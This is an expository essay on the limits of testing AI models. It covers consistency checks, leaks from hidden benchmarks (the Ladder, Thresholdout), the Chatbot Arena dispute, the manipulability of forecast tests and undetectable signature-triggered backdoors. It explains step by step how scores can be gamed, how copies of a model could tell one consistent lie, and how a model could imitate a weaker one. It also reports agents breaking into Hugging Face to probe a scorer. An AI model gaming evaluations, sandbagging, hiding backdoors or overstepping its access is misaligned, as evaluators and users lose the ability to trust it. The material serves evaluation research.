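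Training for accuracy does not guarantee consistency either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced a small model's contradictions by 15 per cent overall, as measured by the profit a trader could make from them. But contradictions between its forecasts for an event and for the event's opposite rose by 46 per cent.

The latest results, from November 2026, are for GPT-5.1 with access to web search. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, asked it 1,587 questions, along with related ones that it answered separately. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should total 100 per cent, but the total was typically off by about 22 points (a mean squared error of 0.047). They then trained a smaller model to reconcile the related forecasts after reading them together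 with the reasoning behind them. This reduced the squared error by 89 per cent and improved the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, by about 9 per cent. A language model without this training removed every contradiction they measured in that comparison, but made the Brier score 4 per cent worse.

Yuan and colleagues wanted better forecasts and were not testing for dishonesty, but their method is still a warning to testers because it works by showing one model all the related questions. If a developer ran such a step behind its chatbot's interface, the copies would no longer be separate, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

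### False stories without contradictions

Copies that never contradict each other may still be lying. If we remove "x or y or z" and "not x or not y or not z" from the eight clauses, two assignments satisfy the remaining six, one with every variable true and the other with every variable false. If the variables record whether an agent did each of three things, and it did all three, copies that deny all three will still pass every round, because the game checks only that some consistent story exists.

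The same is true of consistency tests. A forecaster that gives every event a 50 per cent chance passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks without using any information about the world. Couteau and colleagues mention an interactive proof that a model's conditional probabilities approximately fit some joint distribution (a single set of probabilities for all the events together), but that distribution need not match how often the events happen.

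Cross-checking works best against a lie that conflicts with many other details, especially if the copies have to improvise. An agent that falsely claims to have run a program may also have to invent the program's output, running time and error messages, and separate copies may invent different ones. Cross-checking works less well against a model that falsely presents itself as cautious and obliging in every session, because the model has little to invent and more copies will only give the same answers. The same is true of a model that consistently imitates a weaker one.

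To expose a coherent false story, the tester needs a fact that doesn't come from the model. In the example with six clauses, an independent log showing that x is true would rule out the false story.

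## How scores reveal a hidden test: leaderboards and private benchmarks

Testers can keep such facts in a hidden test, a set of questions or answers that the developer never sees. But they usually report scores, and every score depends on the hidden answers. Suppose a test has 4,000 true-or-false questions, and a developer submits a list of guesses and learns its exact score. The developer then changes the first guess and resubmits the list. The score rises if the new guess is right and falls if the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the developer learns every answer after 4,001 submissions and can then score 100 per cent with a program that merely looks them up.

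### How much a verdict can help a cheat

A short argument limits what a cheat can gain from T yes-or-no verdicts. Imagine a cheat that receives the verdicts and uses them to plan a final attempt. A second cheat receives none. It tosses a coin in place of each verdict and otherwise does exactly what the first would do. With probability 2^-T, all its tosses match the verdicts that the tester would have given, and it then makes the same final attempt as the first. Its chance of success is therefore at least 2^-T times the first cheat's. Turned round, this says that

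chance with T verdicts ≤ 2^T × best chance without verdicts.

If a cheating system has at most a 2^-40 chance of passing without feedback, seeing ten pass/fail verdicts can raise that chance to at most 2^-30, or about one in a billion. After forty verdicts, the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the chance of cheating successfully.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove a more general version in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, replacing 2^T with the number of different reports the tester could have made. A score with 1,000 possible values therefore counts about as much as ten verdicts.

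A cheater can sometimes gain everything the bound allows. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2010), by Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, describes how a client with a weak computer can send calculations to a worker it doesn't trust. The client first scrambles its program so that each possible answer has its own secret code, such as 128 random bits for "yes" and another 128 for "no". The worker runs the scrambled program on encrypted data and sends back the code for the right answer, still encrypted. Because the worker never sees the codes, it can give a wrong answer only by guessing one, with a chance of 2^-128. The client can reuse the scrambled program for many calculations.

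The guarantee fails if the worker learns whether the client accepted its answers. The encryption lets the worker compute on data it can't read, so it can prepare a reply that contains the right code if the code's first bit is 0 and nonsense if the bit is 1. The client's verdict then reveals the bit. If the worker knows that the right answer to each of a series of calculations is "no", it can learn the whole code for "no" from 128 verdicts and send that code later when the right answer is "yes". The client can prevent this by keeping its verdicts secret. It can also scramble the program again after each rejection, but that takes about as much work as doing the calculation itself.

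About half of the worker's trick replies fail, so a client that stopped at the first rejection would reveal very little. T verdicts would then have only T + 1 possible histories, because the first rejection comes at one of the T answers or not at all. A thousand verdicts would multiply the cheat's chance by at most 1,001, compared with 2^1000 if the client continued after rejections. Dwork and colleagues use the same counting for SparseValidate, a procedure that answers many yes-or-no questions about a hidden data set but stops after a fixed number of failures, which limits the number of possible histories.

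### Reusing a hidden test set

A holdout set is data that statisticians set aside for checking a result. It is reliable if the analyst fixes every hypothesis before seeing any scores. With 4,000 true-or-false questions and 1,000 submissions fixed in advance, every score will be within 4 percentage points of that system's true accuracy, with 99 per cent confidence. This guarantee no longer holds once each submission depends on earlier scores, a problem studied in adaptive data analysis.

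Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs far fewer submissions than changing one guess at a time. The developer submits random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The kept lists are right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions produce a combined list that gets about 61 per cent of the 4,000 hidden answers right, though it would get only 50 per cent right on new questions.

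Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated competition that copied the scoring method of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. The competition had 12,000 random answers, and the leaderboard used 4,000 of them. The leaderboard score climbed steadily with the number of submissions, while the score on the other 8,000 answers stayed at chance. Reporting coarser scores gives little protection, because the attack works as long as the scores are accurate to within about 1/√n for n answers. With 4,000 answers that is 1.6 percentage points, so the attack would still work if scores were rounded to whole percentage points.

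Random noise helps more against some attacks than others. One answer out of 4,000 changes the score by only 0.025 percentage points, so if the tester adds noise of about 1 point to each report, a developer that changes one guess at a time needs about 1,600 submissions to learn a single answer. But the majority vote over 1,000 random lists would still score about 57 per cent. The noise must also be fresh and unpredictable, or the developer could subtract it.

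Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout algorithm, Thresholdout, combines noise with a limit on what it reports. The analyst has a separate set of training data and submits a measurement, such as the accuracy of a new model. Thresholdout compares the result on the training data with the result on the holdout set. If they differ by less than a slightly random threshold, it returns the training result. The analyst could have computed that result alone, so learns only that the two agree. Otherwise, Thresholdout returns the holdout result with noise added and deducts one from a budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

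The proof that this works uses differential privacy. A procedure is differentially private when changing any single item in the data would leave each possible report almost as likely as before. An analyst who has seen only such reports can't fit a model closely to particular hidden items. The number of measurements can be exponentially large in n, provided that fewer than about n² of them reveal a disagreement. A tester of AI models could use this idea by publishing sample questions and telling developers only whether their score on the sample is close to their score on the hidden questions.

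Thresholdout has to withhold most of the information it has about the holdout set. Hardt and Ullman, and later Steinke and Ullman, proved that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² questions about a holdout set of n items if an adversary chooses each question based on the earlier answers. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and requires the adversary to know what population the data come from. For 4,000 items, n² is 16 million. People entering a competition will never make that many submissions, but an automated training run that queried the hidden test at every step might.

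### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoid the hardness results by requiring a leaderboard to show only how good each participant's best submission is. Their algorithm, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

On a test of 4,000 answers, an exact score carries up to 12 bits of information, as much as 12 yes-or-no verdicts, so 1,000 submissions can reveal up to 12,000 bits. Under the Ladder, with a margin of 5 percentage points, the best score can improve only about 20 times. A list of which submissions improved it, with their new scores, is enough to reconstruct everything the Ladder reported. By Blum and Hardt's count, that list takes at most about 360 bits.

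For k submissions to a test with n answers, the Ladder's worst-case error is proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n, while the error of a leaderboard with exact scores can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's guarantee is still weak for a small test. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 answers, it allows an error of more than 20 points.

The Ladder did much better than this when Blum and Hardt adapted the majority attack to it in their experiment. The version they tested set its own margin and reported a new score only if the improvement was larger than random variation would easily explain. Its error was no larger than chance alone would produce with that many random submissions. Each time a random list sets a new best score, later lists are less likely to beat it, so the attacker soon gets little new information.

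Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recalculate the leaderboard of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, since the participants had not overfitted the hidden answers much. This shows that the Ladder does little harm in an honest competition, but not whether it was needed. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is often mild partly because a participant who looks at a score only to see whether a new submission clearly beats the last one is in effect already using the Ladder.

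A participant with several accounts can avoid the limit on reports, because each account has its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the hidden test must grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the error down. Commercial AI developers can do something similar when a leaderboard lets them enter many versions of a model.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

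Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a chatbot with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the time. The test has no answer key to steal, and the prompts keep changing. Developers can still benefit from the scores if they see them before deciding which model to release.

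A developer could test private versions of its models on the leaderboard under invented names and publish only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million votes. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 if the separate leaderboard for models that handle images is included. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

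This inflates scores even if the versions are equally good, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be high partly by luck. Singh and colleagues tested the effect by entering the same model twice. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's rebuttal, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, correctly notes that the scores of the identical copies have overlapping margins of error, of about 20 points either way, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. But a developer that picks the best of many versions benefits from this noise. If the margins are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

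The size of the effect is also disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differed, which the researchers chose themselves. Its own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. The figures of 11 and 20 points are both far below 100, and they are compatible because scores based on more votes have smaller random errors.

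New votes correct a lucky score, but the developer keeps the advantage of having chosen a version that Arena voters prefer. LMArena regards this selection as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on how well the voters' preferences match what other users need.

LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer may test as many versions as its system can handle, and that it helped Cohere test nine models before release. It says it has published this policy since March 2024, and it promised to state it more clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would also mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted a limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores.

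LMArena had said in an earlier reply that its policy stopped developers from reporting only their highest score, because LMArena published the score of whichever model they released. The blogger Simon Willison objected that the main problem was that developers could see all the scores before choosing what to release. Because the other scores were unpublished, the public also could not see how a company's other attempts had done.

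### Tests that developers can't prepare for

A developer that knows what kinds of task a test contains can train for the test without seeing its questions. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse this as a game in which a benchmark's designer chooses the rules and several competing developers then decide how to train. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, consider a single developer and ask what the tester should keep secret.

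Truong and colleagues model a developer who must divide a limited training effort among many skills. If a published test covers mathematics and programming, the developer has no reason to put any of that effort into Swahili or recognising fraud. They prove that, for any fixed, published test that leaves some tasks out, the model with the highest score may not be the best overall. The proof treats all tasks as equally important and assumes that a different model does so much better on one omitted task that this outweighs the top scorer's lead on the published test. It shows that such a case always exists, but not how common it is or how much harm it does. A test that left out only trivial tasks would do little harm.

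Their alternative is for the tester to draw a single task at random from a private set, after the developer has finished the model, and to score the model on that task alone. The developer's best plan is to maximise its average score over all the tasks that might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Call these weights π, and let µ be the weights that reflect how much each task matters to society. The loss to society from the developer's choice is then at most

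4B × TV(µ, π),

where B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task, and TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of weights.

Under the developer's weights, the model it chose scores at least as well as the one that would be best for society. The difference between the two models' scores on any single task lies between −B and B, so each unit of weight moved from one task to another changes the average difference by at most 2B. Switching from the developer's weights to society's moves a share TV of the total weight, so the loss is at most 2B × TV. Truong and colleagues use cruder steps in their proof and get a bound twice as large. If B is 0.4 and TV is 0.1, their bound is 0.16 and the tighter one is 0.08.

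The formula doesn't include the actual contents of the tester's private set. The developer trains broadly because it believes the test might cover anything important, even if the tester knows of only a few tasks. But if the developer correctly guesses a narrow set, it will train for that set, and drawing tasks from it at random will achieve nothing. The method depends on the developer overestimating the tester, which is hard to sustain if the test runs every week.

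### How quickly the secret leaks

A score based on one task is also too noisy for a useful ranking. Using k tasks divides the variance by about k, but in Truong and colleagues' model the developer sees the tasks after each round, so it learns k times as much.

Suppose that society cares about F tasks and that the developer starts with exactly the right weights. After it has seen m tasks, its new weights are a mixture, with a share m/(m + F) based on what it has seen and the rest on its original beliefs. The distance from µ is then at most m/(m + F), and the bound on the loss becomes

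4Bm / (m + F).

With F = 1,000 and ten tasks revealed a week, the bound is 0.04B after one week and 0.36B after ten. After 34 weeks, the developer has seen 340 tasks and the bound is slightly more than B. Society can't lose more than B from any choice of model in this setting, so the bound is uninformative from then on. The tighter version of the argument replaces 4B with 2B, which keeps the bound informative until week 100.

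The private test may still be useful at that point. The bound describes the worst case, in which the revealed tasks are very misleading about what matters. If the tester drew its tasks in proportion to their importance, a developer that learned the pattern would train for the right things, and revealing the tasks would do no lasting harm.

### Adding newly discovered tasks

Truong and colleagues therefore say that the tester should add kinds of task that it has neglected, instead of replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind. Such replacements stop developers from reusing answers, but developers still learn which kinds come up. The tester could find neglected kinds through audits, or through users' complaints about failures that the test did not predict.

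In the mathematical version, the tester finds one gap in each round and is more likely to find a large gap than a small one. It then moves a share ρ of the test's weight to the missing task and others like it. What the developer learned in earlier rounds gradually goes out of date, so the number of observations that are still useful levels off at about k/ρ. If the tester reveals ten tasks a week (k = 10) and shifts 10 per cent of the weight each time (ρ = 0.1), about 100 observations remain useful. With F = 1,000, the bound on the loss from leakage then stays at about 0.36B instead of rising until it is too large to be informative.

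The test becomes more representative as the tester corrects it, but some error remains because each correction concentrates on one area. Truong and colleagues say in their main text that this error vanishes if corrections are rare. In their appendix, however, the error term doesn't depend on how often the tester corrects the test. The error disappears only if every correction spreads weight over all tasks in proportion to their importance, and a tester that could do that would already know how to write the perfect test.

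They tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. They used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question depended on eight underlying skills. The simulation had a pool of 400 tasks and a developer with a fixed amount of ability to divide among the eight skills. The tester knew only four of the skills, which left it with 90 of the 400 tasks.

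With a published test, the simulated developer neglected the other four of the eight skills, and publishing more of the 90 tasks didn't help. With the random test, the result approached the social optimum if the developer knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks to train on. Over 200 rounds without corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster if the tester used more tasks per round. With corrections, the loss rose and then fell. The total loss varied roughly a hundredfold depending on the number of tasks and the rate of correction. It was highest when the tester revealed many tasks and corrected slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many real benchmarks work.

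Truong and colleagues' formula for the best number of tasks per round was less successful. It gave about 10 at a slow rate of correction, where the best number in the simulation was 3, and 12 at a faster rate, where the best was 34. They consider the formula good enough because a wide range of numbers did almost equally well at the faster rate.

The simulation took its questions from real data, but its developer behaved as the theory assumes, and no one trained a model. It therefore illustrates the theory but doesn't test whether companies respond to private tests this way. The remedy may also be slow. HELM, a collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds each year. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check.

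### From the developer to the model

In all these cases, the developer, rather than the model, learns from the scores. The submitted model may contain no information about leaderboards and may never detect that it is being tested. It can still benefit from what the developer learned, because the developer decides which version to release and what to train it on.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of training on Arena data. Developers receive the prompts that Arena visitors send to their models, and those with more models on the site receive more of them. When Cohere went from having one version on the site to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. The researchers trained copies of a model on different mixtures of data, keeping the total amount of training the same. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard,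 a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model gained little on other tasks.

LMArena replies that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts with a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would rise by as much in the public vote. Singh and colleagues note that scores on ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena are 98.6 per cent correlated. But that figure comes from existing models, and a model trained on Arena data might improve more on one than on the other. The experiment does show that training on the kind of prompt a test uses can double a model's score on such prompts without making it much better at anything else.

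Reinforcement learning reveals the same information to the model more directly, because every reward is a score. In OpenAI's experiments with o3, the model became more responsive to what graders reward as this training went on. What a model learns this way is stored in its weights, so starting a fresh session doesn't erase it. A tester who wants to keep a test secret therefore has to count every score that influences training, including scores the developer uses only to choose between checkpoints.

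Some models may look for information about the hidden test themselves. METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. When the tested model is an agent with network access, limiting the scores the tester reports is not enough, because the agent may be able to reach the scorer directly.

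## Forecasters who pass a known test without knowledge

When someone forecasts the future, the tester has no answer key to hide. Suppose a forecaster claims to know the probability of rain on each coming day. The tester can only record his forecasts and later compare them with the weather. Economists have studied whether this lets her tell a real expert from an impostor who knows how she will judge the record. If there is one forecaster, a fixed number of days and no restriction on how the weather might behave, she can't, even if her test uses secret coin tosses.

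### Calibration

The usual standard is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which he forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability he forecasts. This is a good way to catch honest people who are overconfident. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) cites Philip Tetlock's study of pundits between 1985 and 2005, in which optimists gave a probability of 65 per cent to favourable developments that happened only 15 per cent of the time.

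To score a forecaster, the tester takes each forecast p that he used and calculates

(share of days with forecast p) × (share of those days with rain − p)²,

then adds up the results. A perfect score is zero. Suppose the weather alternates between dry and wet. A forecaster who says 50 per cent every day scores zero, as does one who correctly alternates between 0 and 100 per cent. One who alternates between 10 and 90 per cent scores 0.01, which is worse than the first forecaster's score, although his forecasts are far more useful.

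The tester can catch the forecaster who always says 50 per cent by checking odd and even days separately. But if two dry days alternate with two wet ones, half of the odd days and half of the even days are wet, and he passes again. She could then catch him by separately checking days that follow two dry ones. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that even if she uses every rule for choosing days that a computer program can apply, some forecasting method eventually satisfies them all, whatever the weather.

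### How coin tosses help the forecaster

A test that compares only the average forecast with the overall share of wet days is very easy to cheat. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a forecaster who starts with a 50 per cent chance of rain. He then says 100 per cent if his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of wet days, and 0 if they add up to more. In effect, he predicts that each day will be like the day before. The two totals never differ by more than half a day, so after 100 days the averages agree to within half a percentage point.

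A calibration test would catch him, because some of the days for which he forecast a 100 per cent chance of rain will be dry. Any fixed rule can fail a calibration test. If the weather is dry whenever the rule gives 50 per cent or more, and wet otherwise, every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points and the score is at least 0.25.

In 1998, Foster and Vohra found a randomised forecasting method and proved that it almost certainly becomes calibrated on any sequence of weather. The weather may depend on all the earlier forecasts, but not on the random draw used for the current one.

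A simple method, close to one that Foster published in 1999, shows why this works. The forecaster uses only the forecasts 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent, and records how often it rained after each. If the rain has so far matched one of them, he uses that one. Otherwise, every forecast has been either too low or too high. A forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 100 can't be too low, so there must be two neighbours, say 40 and 50, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. He picks one of these two at random, with odds that depend on the size of their past errors. Rain improves his record if he picked 50 and worsens it if he picked 40, and a dry day does the opposite. On average, the two effects nearly cancel whether or not it rains, because the forecasts are only 10 points apart. Spacing the forecasts more closely reduces the remaining error.

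### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that tests other than calibration can also be passed without knowledge if they meet two conditions. The test must reach a verdict after a fixed number of days, and it must pass a true expert, who announces the real probabilities, with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. An impostor who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass any such test with a probability as close to 1 − ε as he likes, on every possible sequence.

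For example, suppose the forecaster must give a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry over ten days. The tester fails him if the actual sequence is among the 51 that he considered least likely. In any forecast, the 51 least likely sequences have a total probability of at most 51/1,024, or about 5 per cent, so a true expert passes at least 95 per cent of the time. An impostor can pick 51 sequences at random, give each a slightly lower probability than the rest, and give the rest equal probabilities. Whatever the weather, the chance that he picked the actual sequence is 51/1,024, so he also passes 95 per cent of the time.

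The general proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and "nature", which is just a name for whatever produces the weather:

1. Nature chooses the weather for all n days, possibly at random. The forecaster chooses a forecasting rule, also possibly at random. He wins if he passes the test.
2. Suppose nature had to announce its odds first. The forecaster could then work out the probability of rain on each day, given the weather so far, and use it as his forecast. His forecasts would be the real probabilities, so he would pass with probability at least 1 − ε.
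3. He therefore has a good reply to every strategy that nature might announce. But the replies differ, and in reality he doesn't know nature's strategy.
4. The minimax theorem says that, in a game of this kind, it makes no difference which side has to announce its odds first. The forecaster must therefore have a single random strategy that passes with probability 1 − ε, or as close to it as he likes, against everything nature might do.

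Sandroni used Ky Fan's 1953 version of the minimax theorem, which allows for infinitely many possible forecasts. The second step depends on the requirement that the test pass every true expert. That requirement protects experts, but it also gives the impostor a good reply to each of Nature's strategies. Nature gains nothing by randomising, because a random choice among probability distributions is itself a probability distribution, and the impostor can announce it.

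Punishing failure more severely doesn't deter the impostor either. Olszewski and Sandroni consider a version of the problem in which the forecaster receives a fee and pays a penalty if the test later rejects him. With ε at 5 per cent, a true expert may face a 5 per cent risk of the penalty, so he will accept the contract only if the penalty is at most 20 times the fee. An impostor can keep his risk to barely more than 5 per cent. He will therefore accept any contract that every true expert would accept, if the fee is even slightly higher than the experts' minimum.

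### Testers who choose their test at random

The proof still works if the tester secretly picks one of several tests, for example by choosing at random which days to score. Each combination of forecasts and weather then leads to a probability of passing instead of a definite verdict, but a true expert still passes with probability at least 1 − ε, so the forecaster still has a good reply to each strategy of nature. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) confirms that the result holds if the forecaster correctly anticipates the tester's probability of picking each test, even if he doesn't know which one she picked.

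Secret coins worked in the graph protocol because the verifier's coin determined the right answer. Here the right answer depends on the weather, which the tester knows no more about than the impostor does. Her coin only determines how she examines the record.

The guarantee no longer holds if the forecaster doesn't know the odds. Olszewski and Sandroni give an example with two days, and so four possible sequences of weather. The tester chooses one sequence, and fails the forecaster if it occurs and he gave it a probability below 5/8. This is a poor test, because it guarantees a true expert only a 3/8 chance of passing. A forecaster who knows the tester's choice can give that sequence a probability of 5/8 and be certain to pass. One who doesn't know can do this for only one sequence at a time, because two sequences can't both have a probability of 5/8. However he randomises, there is at least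 one sequence to which he gives a probability of 5/8 or more at most a quarter of the time. If the tester chooses that sequence and it occurs, his chance of passing is at most 1/4.

The tester can't achieve this by choosing among the four sequences with equal odds. Three times out of four, she would choose a sequence that doesn't occur, and any forecaster would pass. To do better, she has to know something about the impostor's habits. Olszewski and Sandroni show that if the two sides choose at the same time, the game may have no equilibrium, since each side can exploit a strategy it predicts. They also prove that a forecaster who knows only that the test passes true experts at least half the time has no random strategy that guarantees any chance of passing. A tester with unpredictable habits may therefore catch an impostor, but she has no guarantee like the graph protocol's.

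### Comparing rival experts

The tester can do better if she has two forecasters and one is a true expert. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that compares how likely each forecaster's probabilities made the actual weather. Suppose the real chance of rain is 80 per cent every day. The expert forecasts 80 per cent, and the impostor forecasts 50 per cent. Each wet day multiplies the expert's lead by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After 30 days, 24 of them wet, the expert's forecasts make the weather about 325 times as likely as the impostor's do.

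The expert is unlikely to lose clearly, whatever the impostor forecasts. To compare them, we can divide the probability that the impostor gave to the weather so far by the probability that the expert gave it. The expected value of this ratio never rises above 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An impostor can avoid losing clearly by staying close to the real probabilities, but then his forecasts are nearly as good as the expert's.

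This works only if the impostor can't predict his rival. If he knows the rival's forecasting method and how the tester will compare them, he again faces a known test, and Foster and Vohra point out that the earlier results then apply. At least one forecaster must also be a true expert, because Olszewski and Sandroni proved in another paper that if no forecaster knows the real probabilities, they can all pass such a test without coordinating.

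Feinberg and Stewart proposed a related method called cross-calibration, in which the tester checks the weather separately for each combination of forecasts. If one forecaster says 80 per cent and the other says 50 per cent on the same days, the share of wet days can't match both. A true expert passes whatever the others do. But as *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) notes, the test ranks two forecasters only if one passes and the other fails, and Feinberg and Stewart's analysis assumes infinitely many days.

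### Limits on computing power

The minimax theorem shows that a successful strategy exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Even if each day is only rainy or dry, thirty days of weather have more than a billion possible sequences. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a test that the tester can run quickly but an impostor can pass only by solving a very hard computational problem.

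The 2006 version of Fortnow and Vohra's paper uses factoring as an example. Wet and dry days stand for ones and zeros, and the sequence can encode a number followed by its prime factors. The test fails the forecaster only if the factors are correct and he gave them a probability below, say, 5 per cent after the number had appeared. A true expert fails less than 5 per cent of the time, because events he gives a probability below 5 per cent happen less than 5 per cent of the time. To pass whatever happens, an impostor must give the right factors of every number a probability of at least 5 per cent. Anyone could then draw possible factors at random from his forecasts and find the right ones after about 20 attempts on average, but no one knows an efficient way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer. In a harder version of the test, the sequence encodes the conversation in an interactive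 proof, and the impostor must be able to act as an honest prover for any claim in PSPACE.

Fortnow and Vohra show that no efficient method can cheat every quick test, but particular tests may still be easy to cheat. An impostor who faces an ordinary calibration test needs only a record of his past errors, and real weather data don't encode the factors of large numbers. So Fortnow and Vohra's conclusion that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting seems too strong.

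### Ruling out some theories in advance

A tester who knows something about the weather can rule out some forecasts in advance. Suppose she knows that the daily chance of rain is always 90 per cent or always 10 per cent. The forecaster must say which, and she fails him if the weather on most days doesn't match his answer. Over a few weeks, an expert is almost certain to pass, while an impostor can do little better than guess.

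Sandroni's proof fails here at the second step. If nature tossed a coin to choose between the two climates, the forecaster's best reply would be to say 50 per cent on the first day and, if that day was wet, 82 per cent on the second. The tester doesn't allow this reply, because it matches neither climate's forecasts. If she allowed every mixture of permitted theories, the impostor could usually pass again. Olszewski and Sandroni prove this for classes of theories that contain all their own mixtures and meet a technical condition called compactness. One such class contains every theory in which the probability of a sequence of wet and dry days doesn't depend on their order.

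The tester can restrict the theories less severely than in the example with two climates. Olszewski and Sandroni describe a test that excludes only theories whose forecasts are too often close to 50 per cent. To pass, the forecaster's theory must make the actual weather several times as likely as a fair coin would. If the test runs for long enough, a true expert with a permitted theory will probably pass, but whatever strategy an impostor uses, there is a permitted kind of weather for which it will probably fail. However, the tester will reject a true expert if the weather is like a series of coin tosses.

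### Tests that never have to finish

The other condition of Sandroni's theorem is that the test ends after a fixed number of days. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a test without this limit that rarely rejects a true expert and that no impostor can be sure of passing. Dekel and Feinberg had constructed such a test earlier. The forecaster must submit a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every day after every possible history.

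This is of little practical use, because Olszewski and Sandroni also proved that, for any number of days, an impostor can choose a strategy that will probably avoid rejection for at least that long. Shmaya proved that if the forecaster announces only one forecast at a time, an impostor can cheat any test that mathematicians would be likely to write down, even if the test uses an infinite record.

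### Chatbots and questions with known answers

The theorem applies most directly when a chatbot gives probabilities for events whose outcome the tester doesn't know. Testers also commonly use calibration to judge the confidence chatbots express in their answers, and this test is just as easy to cheat. A model that answers four-option questions at random and always reports 25 per cent confidence is calibrated without any knowledge of the subject. The tester should therefore also check how often the answers are right.

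A benchmark that ranks several models by the accuracy of their forecasts works better, because it compares them with each other. Foster and Vohra make the same distinction about scoring rules, which reward forecasters for giving high probabilities to what happens. These rules are good for comparing two forecasters, but they can't show whether a single forecaster knows the real probabilities unless the tester already knows how unpredictable the events are. The top-ranked model may therefore know more than its rivals and still not know the real probabilities.

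In most chatbot tests, unlike in weather forecasting, the tester can choose questions whose answers she already knows. Sandroni's tester has to pass every possible true expert because she doesn't know the truth. A tester with an answer key can fail anyone who contradicts it, and a model that doesn't know the answers can't get them by randomising. She can also test forecasting this way by asking about events that have already happened, provided the model didn't read about them in training.

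Developers make another kind of forecast when they use test results to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. The tester can't know the answer in advance, so a good record over many releases is weak evidence that the tests are informative. If misbehaviour rates varied between models without any trend, a developer could always predict the average of past models and be right on average without running any tests. To show that the tests are informative, the developer would have to predict which models will do better or worse than that average.

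## Behaviour that outside testing cannot find: backdoors and imitation of weaker models

Testers with an answer key can fail a model that gets their questions wrong, but they learn nothing about inputs they never try. A model could do well on every test question and behave differently on an input that testers can't guess. It could also do badly on purpose by imitating a weaker model exactly. In both cases, there are theorems about what a black-box tester cannot find out.

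### A trigger that testers can't guess

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor and then sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval, such as different final digits in the amount requested. The model would still do well when the bank tested it on past applications.

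The trigger in the main construction is a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing any message and a public key for checking signatures. Someone with only the public key can't produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others. The backdoored model contains the public key and checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the backdoor decides the output. Otherwise the original model does.

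Random inputs almost never contain a valid signature, and a tester who found one by querying the model would have forged it. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that no one can forge signatures efficiently. Suitable signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on such functions existing, although no one has proved that they do. The guarantee also covers only efficient testers, which run in polynomial time, because a tester with unlimited time could try every possible signature.

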